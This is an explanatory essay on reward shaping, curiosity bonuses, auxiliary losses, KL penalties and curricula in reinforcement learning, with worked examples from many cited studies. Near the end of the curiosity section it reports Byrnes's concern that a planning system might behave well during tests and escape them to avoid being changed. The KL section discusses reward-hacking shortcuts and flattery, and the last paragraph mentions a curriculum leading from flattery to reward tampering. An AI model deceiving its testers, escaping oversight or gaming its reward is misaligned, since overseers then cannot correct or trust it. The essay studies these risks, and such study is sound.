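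*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the 2012 result to keep improving a learned potential throughout training. Bahrpeyma lists the guarantee as claimed but not confirmed, and notes that the method recomputes stored rewards from the latest potential.

Bahrpeyma also compares 21 methods that revise an added bonus during training, sorting them by the strength of their guarantee, from exact preservation of the best policy to no guarantee. Some adjust the bonus according to how well the agent does on the true reward, but none of these provably preserves the best policy. The theory does not rule out a method that does both, and Bahrpeyma does not claim to cover the whole field. The gap is still inconvenient, because a developer would measure performance on the true reward to notice that a bonus was doing harm.

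### Learners that stop short of the best policy

These results compare policies by their return, but a real learner has limited time and may never find the best policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments show how much results can vary even when the guarantee holds. They did 160 training runs with PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Their agents saw only a small patch of the grid around them. The theorem still applies, apart from the small time-limit term, because the bonuses cancel along every path, whatever the agent can see.

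In the lava grid, a potential based on walking distance to the goal sped up learning compared with no bonus. A potential based on straight-line distance, which can lead an agent into a dead end, made no detectable difference. The researchers also tried a bonus that rewarded progress but did not penalise retreat, as in the first bicycle experiments. They calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares was worth roughly as much as reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task.

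Some agents failed to learn even with a correct bonus. In a version with a wall instead of lava, some agents with the walking-distance potential and the smaller field of view got stuck in loops and never recovered. One possible cause was a small reward for standing still. When the potential is −1 and γ is 0.99, an agent that does not move receives 0.99 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.01 per step. The researchers removed this reward by adding a constant to the potential, but some agents still got stuck, so the reward alone does not explain the failure. Müller and Kudenko had already found that adding such a constant measurably affects how well neural networks learn, although it makes no difference in the idealised theory.

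### A running robot

Most early tests of potential-based shaping used grids or other simple systems. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tried it on a simulated humanoid robot that had to run at a commanded speed and turn at a commanded rate. They compared three set-ups, with ten training runs each:

- The *baseline* rewarded following the commands and penalised such things as high torque and jerky movement.
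- *Direct shaping* added a reward at every step for keeping the body upright, keeping it near a height of 0.60 metres, and keeping the legs straight and symmetrical.
- *Potential-based shaping* used the same three measures as potentials, so it rewarded improvements in them.

Potential-based shaping led to slightly higher baseline reward, slightly sooner. The more noticeable benefit was consistency between runs, with a reward variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline.

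The designers had picked a target height of 0.60 metres by hand as a guide, although keeping to it was not part of the task. With direct shaping, the trained robot still kept close to the target, running at an average height of 0.596 metres, while with potential-based shaping it ran at 0.639 metres.

The researchers then varied the weight of each bonus from 0.1 to 10 times its normal value. Heavily weighted direct bonuses made the policy sacrifice performance on the baseline rewards. The bonus for staying upright was especially harmful, because a running body naturally leans and sways. The potential-based bonuses worked over a much wider range of weights, so they are safer when a designer is unsure how strong a bonus should be.

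Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the bonus to make training more stable, so this was not quite a test of the theorem. They used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) but still discounted future rewards by 0.99. As with the penalty of 1 for stepping back from B, the terms then don't cancel completely. The total is the same as if the agent also received a direct reward of (1 − γ)Φ at every step, which is a hundredth of the potential. The agent therefore still had a very weak incentive to move towards the target height.

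Both kinds of shaping also stopped the robot from running with its legs turned inwards, as it tended to do under the baseline policies. The researchers think this stance helped the robot avoid falling early in training and then persisted, even though it made fast turns harder. If so, the potential-based bonus worked as intended, by helping the robot avoid settling into a stance that the baseline rewards did not favour in the long run.

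### Why developers still use bonuses without the guarantee

Jeon and colleagues observe that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics uses direct bonuses, even though any bonus that depends only on the state is trivial to convert to potential-based form. One reason not to convert a bonus is that the designer may want it to change the final behaviour. For example, a penalty for high torque protects the motors, but in potential-based form it would cancel out over time and no longer discourage high torque. Jeon and colleagues kept their own torque penalty as an ordinary reward.

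Other bonuses have no obvious potential function. A novelty bonus depends on what the agent has already seen as well as on its current state, though researchers have put some of these bonuses in potential-based form. Language models now write reward functions, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the ones it studies don't follow this form and so aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

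The same paper compares bonuses that the agent can collect repeatedly with one-time rewards for reaching a milestone. One-time rewards prevent endless circling, but they can still change the best policy. Suppose the two-state task has a milestone one step from A, away from the goal, with a one-time reward of 2. Visiting it, returning to A and then going to the goal is worth 2 + 0.9³ × 3 ≈ 4.19, compared with 2.7 for going straight there. The agent makes the detour in every episode but still reaches the goal, so a developer may accept the detour.

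Potential-based shaping also isn't guaranteed to speed up learning. Bahrpeyma cites work by Gupta and colleagues that found settings in which it substantially impairs performance. A developer with a fixed training budget cares about the policy the learner actually reaches, and a bonus that changes the best policy may still help the learner reach a better policy within that budget, as the reward for variety did in the corridors with hidden worms.

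## What does a curiosity bonus teach, and can it be made harmless?

A curiosity bonus depends on what the agent has already seen, so the shaping theorem's guarantee normally doesn't apply to it. The agent may learn to explore just enough to solve its task, or to prefer novelty to the task.

### Three ways to measure novelty

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state:

F = α/n(s)

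Here n(s) is the number of visits to state s, including the present one, and α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 1, the first visit earns 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. A screen image rarely repeats exactly, so in large environments designers use *pseudo-counts*, which also count visits to similar states. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues tried a pseudo-count bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the agent must get past several dangers before it scores any points. Their agent explored 15 rooms with the bonus and 2 without it.

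In 2017, Pathak and colleagues rewarded an agent for failing to predict what would happen next. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, write this bonus as

F = (η/2) · ‖ê(s′) − e(s′)‖²

where e(s′) is a list of features of the next state, ê(s′) is a model's prediction of those features from the current state and action, and η sets the size. The features come from a second network, which learns to work out from two successive states which action the agent took. This makes it concentrate on things the agent can influence. With no reward except this bonus, an agent learned to get through more than 30 per cent of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*

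*Random network distillation*, or RND, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the prediction error for the current state instead of the next one:

F = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The network f has random weights that never change. A second network, f̂, learns to predict f's output on the states the agent visits, so its error is small in familiar states and large in unfamiliar ones. RND was the first method to beat the average human score in *Montezuma's Revenge* without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

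### Novelty bonuses for language models

Researchers have adapted all these ideas to language models that learn to reason. A model rewarded only for correct final answers often settles into repetitive patterns of reasoning, so researchers add a novelty bonus to encourage it to try others.

*Count Counts* (2025) uses pseudo-counts, which it estimates with random coin flips. Each time a piece of reasoning occurs, the method assigns it random values of +1 or −1, and a small network learns to predict them. If similar reasoning has occurred n times, the best prediction is the average of n coin flips, whose square is typically about 1/n. An output closer to zero therefore indicates more familiar reasoning. The bonus led to more varied reasoning and better results on difficult benchmarks.

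*Navigate the Unknown* (2025) adapts RND by giving one novelty reward for each complete answer. If every partial answer counted as a state, a 1,000-token answer would contain 1,000 states, and long answers would dominate the predictor's training. *ExTra* (2026) avoids training an extra network by measuring the distance between answers' sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning.

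Novelty is hard to define for text. Yang and colleagues warn that some measures that take little compute count surprising words as new ideas, so a model can raise its score by writing incoherently. They also note that most methods fix the size of the bonus, although the right size may vary between tasks and stages of training. They describe one method, i-MENTOR, which gives the bonus only for incorrect answers, so it never favours one correct answer over another. They suggest training separate policies for exploring and for solving the task, which has made training more stable in classical reinforcement learning.

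### The noisy television

The best-known failure of prediction-error bonuses is the *noisy television*. Suppose an agent exploring a maze finds a screen that shows a random image whenever the agent presses a button. The agent can never learn to predict the next image, so it keeps receiving the bonus and may stay in front of the screen forever.

Lidayan and colleagues reproduced this in a row of eight states with a task reward at the far end. In two states near the start, a "watch TV" action moved the agent to one of the two at random. The agent's model could predict the result correctly only half the time, however long it trained. Each wrong prediction was off by one state, so watching earned an average bonus of η/4 per step indefinitely. When η was 4 or more, the agent reliably learned to watch TV and collected almost none of the task reward.

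Rewarding the opposite can fail too. An agent that gets a bonus for accurate predictions may sit in front of a blank wall.

An RND agent is less likely to get stuck watching a television that switches randomly between a few images. Each image becomes familiar and the bonus disappears, even though the agent still can't predict which one comes next. A television with endless new images would still keep it watching. RND can also miss something worth exploring if familiar-looking states are connected in an unfamiliar way.

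### Which bonuses fade

A bonus that fades with experience is less likely to change the final policy than one that does not. If n(s) counts visits over all of training and the number of states is finite, no policy can keep collecting large bonuses forever. Eventually the bonuses become too small to outweigh the task reward the agent would give up for them. The RND bonus also fades if the predictor can learn to imitate the random network on everything the agent sees.

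A bonus based on visit counts does not fade over training if the counts reset every episode. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, used such a bonus in DoorKey, a small grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal for a reward of 1. In one version, the bonus for entering a new square, α, was 0.025 and the discount factor, γ, was 0.995. Reaching the goal one step later reduces the discounted task reward by at most 0.005, while entering a new square adds 0.025, so a detour can increase the total reward in every episode. With α at 0.005 and γ at 0.99, a one-step delay can reduce the task reward by up to 0.01, twice the bonus for a new square, and the bonus rarely changes the best policy.

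Bonuses for random behaviour don't fade either. In another of Lidayan and colleagues' tests, the agent could pull any of 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10. It also received a bonus for variety, equal to ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls. Always pulling the right lever earns 10 per pull and no bonus, while rotating through ten levers, including the right one, earns an average of 1 per pull plus a bonus of 10 × ln 10 ≈ 23. The trained agent kept switching between the right lever and others.

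Even a fading bonus can distort behaviour for a long time. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents trained with RND seek out danger once easy novelty runs out, a habit called "dancing with skulls". This is probably because agents seldom survive dangerous situations for long, so those situations stay unfamiliar.

### Paying the bonus back

Forbes and colleagues proposed a way to convert almost any curiosity bonus into potential-based form. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when it has to pay them all back with interest. If the episode has N steps, numbered from 0, the payment at the last step is

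Σ F_n / γ^(N−1−n), summed over all earlier steps n.

For example, suppose an episode has four steps, γ is 0.9, and the agent receives bonuses of 1, 0 and 1 on the first three. At the last step it loses 1/0.9³ + 1/0.9 ≈ 2.48. Discounted to the start, this is 0.9³ × 2.48 ≈ 1.81, which equals the discounted value of the bonuses, 1 + 0.9². The total discounted bonus is therefore zero for every policy.

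This is a form of potential-based shaping. If U_t is the total discounted bonus still to come at step t, then the bonus at that step is F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}, which is the shaping formula with the potential −U_t. The designer never has to calculate U_t, because the bonus is already the required difference and only the last step needs correcting.

The guarantee requires episodes that end and a bonus that doesn't depend on what the agent does later. Bonuses based on counts, prediction error or RND satisfy the second condition. *Empowerment*, which rewards an agent for being in states where its future actions would have a large effect, generally does not.

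A large penalty at the end can teach the agent at first that the places it reaches late in an episode are bad, which is the opposite of what exploration needs. The researchers therefore also tried subtracting the average bonus at every step, so that the final payment is zero on average. Their DoorKey results show how much this mattered:

| Reward | Rare conflict (α = 0.005, γ = 0.99): training steps needed | Steps per episode afterwards | Frequent conflict (α = 0.025, γ = 0.995): training steps needed | Steps per episode afterwards |
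|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 2.95 million | 35.9 | Never learned | 634.8 |
| Bonus, not paid back | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Bonus, paid back | 2.29 million | 37.1 | Never learned | 634.7 |
| Bonus minus its average, paid back | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

Where the bonus often conflicted with the task, the corrected version learned nearly five times as fast as the ordinary bonus and found shorter routes. Where conflict was rare, the ordinary bonus was slightly faster. Forbes and colleagues think an agent in an easy environment may learn too early that the bonus is worthless. The method depends on the agent initially failing to account for the final reward adjustment, so it relies on a limitation of the learner, as the wrong rewards in the worm corridors did.

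### Why repayment failed in a long game

The same group later tested the method in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where episodes are much longer. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agent never scored a point when all its bonuses were subtracted at the end of the episode. It failed because the amount subtracted for each bonus grows by a factor of 1/γ per step. With γ at 0.99, a bonus of 1 received a thousand steps before the end leads to a subtraction of about 23,000. Subtracting each bonus after a fixed delay, a variant described in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, avoids this problem. But the shortest delay, one step, worked best, and even then the agent scored less than with ordinary RND.

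In another experiment, the bonus faded steadily to zero by the halfway point of training, leaving only the task reward for the second half. The agent did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

The paper's own method, ADOPS, keeps the bonus but corrects it whenever it would change the agent's choice. The agent estimates its expected task reward and expected bonus separately. If an action is worse than the current policy's average on task reward but the bonus would make it look at least as good overall, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to make it look worse. If an action is at least as good on task reward but the bonus would make it look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus. The best version applied these corrections gradually because the estimates are poor early in training. It outscored ordinary RND over 20 runs each (p = 0.038).

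ADOPS works without episodes and allows bonuses that depend on future actions. However, its proof assumes that value estimates are accurate and that the training algorithm never settles on a policy that changing one action in one state would clearly improve. The first assumption is hard to meet in environments that call for curiosity, because an agent that has never found a reward has little basis for estimating what leads to it.

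Constrained optimisation, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2022, adjusts the strength of the bonus instead. In outline, it searches for the policy with the highest combined reward among those that do as well on the task as the best policy for task reward alone. It enforces this condition with an automatically adjusted weight, which reduces the bonus's influence when the bonus lowers task reward and increases it when the agent needs to explore.

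If the condition held exactly, the final policy would be optimal for the task. But the developer doesn't know the best achievable task reward, and has to compare the policy with a second one that is still learning. If neither has found the reward, the developer can't tell from the comparison how much task reward is lost because of the bonus. Forbes and colleagues therefore classify the method as having no guarantee, and note that it needs extra networks and computation.

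### Rewarding knowledge instead of surprise

Lidayan and colleagues ask what curiosity is good for. They describe learning as a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, in which the state includes both the agent's physical situation and everything it has observed so far. A learning algorithm is then a policy in this larger problem, and an ideal one accounts for how each action will change the agent's information.

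The value of a state in this problem has two parts. The *value of opportunity* is what the physical situation would be worth to an ideal learner with only its initial knowledge. The *value of information* is how much more reward the learner can expect because of what it has since observed. Searching an empty part of a maze adds value of information because it leaves less to search, while watching random images adds none, even though each one is a surprise. On this account, a bonus helps when it rises with one of these values and otherwise misleads.

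They then define a potential φ on the agent's whole history h, not just on its current state:

F(h_t) = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

The paper's first theorem concerns *meta-learning*, in which an outer training process searches for a good learning algorithm. A bonus leaves the best learning algorithm unchanged in every environment if and only if the bonus has this form.

They tested this with two slot-machine arms, one paying out with probability 0.1 and the other 0.9. The inner agent had ten pulls and did not know which arm was which. At first the outer process produced agents that switched arms too often, so the researchers added a reward for pulling the first arm that had paid out. When they gave this reward as a plain bonus, the resulting agents stayed with that arm even when it was the bad one. When they instead used the number of such pulls as a potential, the outer process found good agents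 faster than without a bonus and still reached the best strategy.

The second theorem covers ordinary reinforcement learning. If φ has an upper limit and never falls during training, then after some point the best policy for the combined reward does almost as well on the task as the best policy for the task reward alone. Over an episode of N steps, the bonuses add up to γᴺφ(end) − φ(start). Because φ never falls and has an upper limit, the amount it can still rise eventually drops below any given ε. From then on, the total bonuses for any two policies differ by at most ε.

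One such potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried so far. In the test with 100 levers, a bonus based on this count made the agent try more levers than it did without a bonus, and the agent still settled on the right one.

Mountain Car was a more realistic test. A car in a valley has to reach a flag on one slope, but its engine is too weak, so it must first build momentum by driving up the other side. It loses 1 point per step until it reaches the flag or 200 steps have passed. Lidayan and colleagues compared three bonuses:

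- **Distance from the valley floor**, added directly, made the car climb further early on, but it then learned to avoid the flag. The researchers multiplied the distance by 4, so at more than 0.25 units from the bottom, each step earned more than the 1 point it cost. Reaching the flag would have ended this income.
- **The same distance as an ordinary potential** did no harm but didn't help, possibly because the car lost the bonus again whenever it rolled back to gather speed.
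- **The greatest distance so far**, smoothed and used as a potential on the history, led the car to the flag sooner without teaching it to avoid the flag.

Prediction error can fall as well as rise, so it does not satisfy the second theorem. The repaired bonus has two parts. One is an ordinary potential based on a fixed model's error in each state. The other is a potential based on the best accuracy the agent's world model has achieved so far on a fixed set of examples. Television noise can't keep improving that accuracy. In the eight-state world, the agent with this bonus stopped watching television and found the task reward sooner than an agent without a bonus.

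The second theorem gives no limit on how long the bonus takes to become harmless. It also assumes that episodes are of equal length, or that a correction is made for those that end early. Many measures of knowledge, such as the number of known digits of π, can grow without limit. A reward for learning more digits, as in Byrnes's example, therefore falls outside the theorem unless the designer caps it. Like the original shaping theorem, the second theorem describes the best-scoring policy, not the goal that a network has learned.

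### When to switch curiosity off

If a bonus is hard to make harmless, a developer can remove it once it is no longer needed. Byrnes thinks this is probably possible with curiosity, and he adds in *The technical alignment problem* that removing the bonus should eventually make the system more capable. He is concerned about when to remove it, but considers this problem less serious than the parts of the alignment problem for which nobody has a plan.

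In Forbes and colleagues' fading experiment, the bonus ended while the agent still needed it, and the agent's score collapsed. This was one schedule in one game, but it suggests that a developer can't just pick an early date to be safe. If the bonus ends too late, a capable system will still be training on a reward for satisfying its own curiosity.

Developers would normally find the right moment by trial and error, training several systems with different switching times, comparing the results and correcting whatever went wrong. Byrnes expects this method to fail for systems that are good enough at planning. If such a system has the goal of satisfying its curiosity and predicts that its designers will change it when they find out, it has a reason to behave well during tests, and perhaps to escape from them, so the experiments themselves could be dangerous.

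How strong this argument is depends on which ability appears first. If a system learns to explore without a bonus well before it can deceive its testers, the developer has a period in which to experiment safely. If deception comes first, there may be no such period. Byrnes does not establish either order, and the experiments with small agents can't settle it because none of those agents could hide anything.

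### Does a capable agent need curiosity at all?

A natural reply is that a capable agent will explore anyway, because information helps it achieve its goals. Someone who wants a better solar cell will run experiments even if they don't enjoy experimenting. Byrnes accepts much of this. He lists gaining knowledge among the things that are useful for almost any long-term goal, and the reply fits his view that the bonus can eventually be removed. It conflicts with his position if it means that developers never need the bonus, or can safely remove it early.

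Lidayan and colleagues give an example that tests the reply. A caterpillar sits on a weed that provides 21 units of food per step. Moving to a nearby bush uses 5 units. The bush has a 10 per cent chance of providing 150 units per step and otherwise provides nothing. The discount factor is 0.95.

- Staying on the weed for ever is worth 21/0.05 = 420.
- An ideal learner checks the bush and returns if it is empty. This is worth about 600, so it explores without any bonus.
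- A learner that plans as if it will never change its mind compares staying on the weed with moving to the bush for good, which is worth only 280. It never checks.

The second learner knows the odds exactly, but it can't take into account that it will learn something and act on what it learns. A learner with this limitation would not explore just because its beliefs about the world became more accurate. Lidayan and colleagues argue that many standard algorithms, including Q-learning and policy-gradient methods, share the limitation, which is why curiosity bonuses help them so often.

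Training can produce the missing ability, though. In the slot-machine test without a bonus, the outer process eventually found agents that explored about as much as they should. It had to try many pairs of arms, and each agent could see the result of a pull immediately. Byrnes has in mind an agent that starts from nothing in a world with rare rewards. That agent gets no such practice. The reply is more plausible for language models because of what they already know from text. Still, the gains in *Count Counts* suggest that today's training methods do not make these models explore as much as would help them.

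The reply therefore shows that an agent can be capable without a drive for novelty, but not that an agent trained with a curiosity bonus lacks one. The two kinds of agent should behave differently when exploring would lower the expected reward. If γ is 0.5 instead of 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 42 and checking the bush only about 14, so a caterpillar that explores only to find food stays where it is. One that values novelty for its own sake may check the bush anyway. A developer could use such cases to test for a drive after removing the bonus, as long as the agent does not recognise the test.

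## How do auxiliary losses and curricula affect the learned goal?

Shaping terms and curiosity bonuses reward an agent for what happens as it acts. Developers also distort training less directly. They train a network to predict things it will never need to report, penalise a policy for being too predictable or for drifting from an earlier model, and choose which situations the agent practises in. An extra prediction gives the agent no new incentive, but it can degrade the agent's representation of its surroundings. A penalty on the policy changes which policy is best. If the agent practises in a narrow range of situations, two different goals can earn the same reward, even when the reward is correct.

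### Extra predictions

An auxiliary loss trains the part of the network that the main task and the extra task share. The developer minimises

L = L_main(θ, φ_main) + λ · L_aux(θ, φ_aux)

Here θ stands for the shared weights, which turn observations into internal features. The weights φ_main belong to the output layers that choose actions, and φ_aux to a separate set of output layers, called a *head*, that makes the extra prediction. The number λ sets how much the extra prediction counts. According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), extra predictions help most when they matter for the task and the agent can't get the answer from its current observation alone, because the network then has to remember or infer it.

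Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, used this method to build UNREAL, an agent for Atari games and for Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional mazes and arenas. They started from an existing algorithm, A3C, and added three losses:

- **Pixel control.** The network learned 400 extra policies, each for changing the picture as much as possible in one small square of the screen.
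- **Reward prediction.** From three successive frames, the network predicted whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. Half of the examples ended in a reward, a far larger share than in ordinary play.
- **Value replay.** The network practised estimating returns on stored experience.

The full loss was the weighted sum

L_A3C + λ_VR · L_VR + λ_PC · Σ L_Q + λ_RP · L_RP,

where the sum runs over the 400 pixel-control policies. On 13 Labyrinth levels, the average score rose from 54 to 87 per cent of an expert human's. UNREAL also needed only about a tenth as much experience to match the best A3C score.

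An agent rewarded for changing the picture might never leave a television showing static. UNREAL had no such incentive because its 400 auxiliary policies never chose an action. They learned from recordings of the main policy's actions and affected behaviour only through the features they shared with it. If a network has enough capacity to perform both the main and auxiliary tasks perfectly, its best main policy is the same with or without the auxiliary ones.

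Real networks have limited capacity, so what they are trained to predict matters. When Jaderberg and colleagues made the network reconstruct the whole image, the agent learned faster at first but ended with a lower score than plain A3C. They suspect that the network used its capacity on irrelevant scenery, because rewarding objects were rarely in view. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that no theory guarantees an auxiliary task will help the main one, and that developers have to tune the weight of its loss.

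### When the two losses pull in different directions

An auxiliary loss can change behaviour even though the reward stays the same. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, illustrate this with a single weight θ and the losses

L_main = (θ − 10)² and L_aux = θ².

Training follows the *gradient* of the loss, which is the direction and steepness of its slope at the current weights. At θ = −20, both losses fall as θ rises, so the auxiliary loss speeds up learning. Between 0 and 10, the main loss pushes θ up and the auxiliary loss pushes it down. With equal weights, the two pushes cancel at θ = 5, so training stops there with a main loss of 25 instead of 0. In general, training stops at θ = 10/(1 + λ), so even a weight of 0.1 leaves θ at about 9.1.

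Du and colleagues' remedy is to use the auxiliary gradient only while the cosine of the angle between it and the main gradient is not negative, meaning that the two do not conflict. They prove that training then reaches a local minimum of the main loss if its steps are small enough, but not that it gets there faster. Estimates of the cosine are noisy. In a test with unrelated image classes, the rule began to exclude the harmful loss only after about 15,000 steps.

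A less drastic remedy, from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), removes only the conflicting part of each gradient. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CORD*, adapted it to language-model agents that learn from task rewards and from a teacher at the same time. The teacher is the same model with written advice about useful skills added to its prompt. Their main version leaves the reward gradient a intact and replaces a conflicting teacher gradient b with

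b − (a·b / ‖a‖²) a.

For example, if a is (2, 0) and b is (−1, 1), adding them gives (1, 1), which halves the initial progress on reward. The correction turns b into (0, 1), so the sum is (2, 1), which preserves all of that progress.

In one log from a shopping task, 48.2 per cent of the gradient pairs conflicted. Unrelated gradients would conflict about half the time, so this figure alone doesn't suggest that the teacher was working against the reward. Removing the conflict still raised the success rate on a set of household tasks by 1.5, 3.9 and 15.9 percentage points with three training methods. On the shopping task, it improved two of the three methods. Yu and colleagues trained each version only once, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

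Conflicting gradients are also an unreliable sign that an auxiliary loss is hurting performance on the main task. *ForkMerge* (2023) found no strong correlation between the two, and the harm was sometimes greater when the gradients agreed. A conflicting gradient can even help by preventing overfitting.

### A robot that stopped following instructions

A recent robotics experiment shows that a sensible extra prediction can do a lot of damage. *Wiring Matters* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot policy to imitate demonstrations, using camera images and a written instruction to produce arm movements. It added a head that had to predict where the gripper would next touch something, which seems closely related to the task.

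| Set-up | Average success on the LIBERO benchmark |
|---|---|
| No extra head | 93.1% |
| Extra head, with its gradient changing the shared network | 85.5% |
| Extra head, with its gradient blocked and its features passed to the part that chooses movements | 96.2% |

When the gradient changed the shared network, success on the benchmark's goal-conditioned tasks fell from over 90 per cent to 62 per cent, even though the main loss was the same. An and colleagues think this happened because the shared network's grasp of language, learned from internet-scale data, is easily corrupted. A success rate doesn't show whether the robot competently moved the wrong object or fumbled the right one, so the drop is evidence that the robot got worse at following instructions, but not necessarily that it learned a new goal.

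Blocking the gradient kept the extra loss from changing the shared network, which the imitation loss continued to train. In the best version, the finished policy relied on the head's features, so the developer could not simply discard the head after training.

### Bonuses for randomness and penalties for drifting

Some added terms depend on the policy itself and change which policy is best. A common one is the *entropy bonus*, α · H(π), where

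H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, and log is the natural logarithm. It is largest when all actions are equally likely, and it keeps the agent from settling on one action too early. Suppose an agent chooses once between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0. Without the bonus, it should always take the better one. With α at 1, the best policy takes it only 73 per cent of the time, and with α at 0.1, more than 99.99 per cent.

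Some algorithms also count future entropy in the return, which encourages the agent to seek situations where it can act randomly without losing reward. If α is the weight on entropy, a room with ten equally good buttons is worth up to α · log 10 ≈ 2.3α more per step than a room with one good button.

For language models, the usual term is the KL penalty described earlier. It keeps the model π close to a *reference model* π_ref, normally the model it started as. The full objective is

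J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is an answer that the model π gives to a prompt, r(y) is its reward, and KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the model's answers. The entropy bonus is a special case. If the reference chooses among n answers at random, KL equals log n − H(π), so penalising KL is the same as rewarding entropy.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain why developers need a KL penalty in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Without one, a model maximizes reward by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. This is true even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, so a model trained to write stories could end up writing the same one every time, which would make it of little use.

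The best policy under the penalty has a simple formula. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Substituting this for r in J(π) cancels the reference model and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as a belief update, with the reference model as the starting belief and the reward as evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for an agent's whole sequence of steps.

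### How much the penalty changes

Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 10 per cent of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula multiplies the probability of every right answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales the total to 1. The optimal share of right answers is therefore

0.1 · e^(1/β) / (0.1 · e^(1/β) + 0.9).

| β | Right answers under the best policy |
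|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2% |
| 0.5 | 45.1% |
| 0.2 | 94.3% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% |

At β = 1, a model that always answers correctly incurs a penalty of at least log 10 ≈ 2.30, so its training score is at most 1 − 2.30 = −1.30. The untrained reference model is wrong nine times out of ten but scores higher, at 0.1.

In long training runs, the KL penalty can come to dominate the loss. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes periodically replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, which lets the model keep improving. If training reached the optimum each time, two rounds at β = 1 would give the same result as one round at β = 0.5, and ten rounds the same as one at β = 0.1. Repeated resets therefore remove the limit on how far the model can move from where it began. Some developers drop the penalty, arguing that models naturally diverge from the reference as they learn to reason.

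The penalty affects the learned goal mainly by preserving what the reference model already does, and it doesn't add any outcome for the model to pursue. If two answers have equal rewards, the optimal policy gives them in the same proportion as the reference model did. A model that flatters the user in 30 per cent of its correct answers will go on doing so if the reward measures only correctness. The formula also can't raise a probability of zero, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so the optimal policy never gives an answer that the reference model would never give.

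For the same reason, the penalty gives limited protection against reward hacking. *ARMOR* (2026) shows that a model can collapse onto a narrow set of shortcuts without incurring a high penalty if the reference model already uses them. If a shortcut makes up 10 per cent of the reference model's answers, using it every time incurs a penalty of β · 2.30, the same as for the right answer in the example. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only counteracts this pressure and needs careful tuning.

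### Rewards for format, length and language

Developers of reasoning models also reward the format of an answer. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards for accuracy and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. A model can follow such a format rule without losing accuracy, so a policy that maximizes the two rewards together usually maximizes accuracy too. The format reward matters most early in training, when a model that fails nearly every problem can still earn it.

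A length penalty more often conflicts with accuracy. Suppose another 4,000 tokens of reasoning would raise the chance of a correct answer from 70 to 80 per cent. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens, the extra reasoning adds 0.10 to the expected reward for correctness and 0.08 to the penalty, so it is worthwhile. At 0.03 per thousand, it adds 0.12 to the penalty, and the best policy is to stop early and be wrong more often.

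*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a test of a reward for staying in one language, using a smaller model with 7 billion parameters that tended to mix languages. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more as training went on. With the reward, its language stayed consistent and its mathematics results were about the same, but its coding results were slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding performance because people find the output easier to read.

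### Easier tasks and lighter robots

A curriculum can help a learner without adding anything to the true reward. In the earlier task of 20 choices in a row, a learner choosing at random almost never succeeds. But the developer can start the learner just before the last choice, with the first 19 already made correctly, so that it needs at most two attempts to find the right option. The developer then moves the starting point back one choice at a time until the learner starts from the beginning. The learner masters the whole task this way in at most 40 attempts.

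The stages of a curriculum can differ in their goals as well as their difficulty. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Quick Chess, which teaches children chess through a series of smaller games. The first game has only pawns on a 5 × 5 board, and the second adds the king and the objective of keeping it alive. An early stage can also teach a habit that later stages build on, as in a language-model curriculum that led from flattery to reward tampering.

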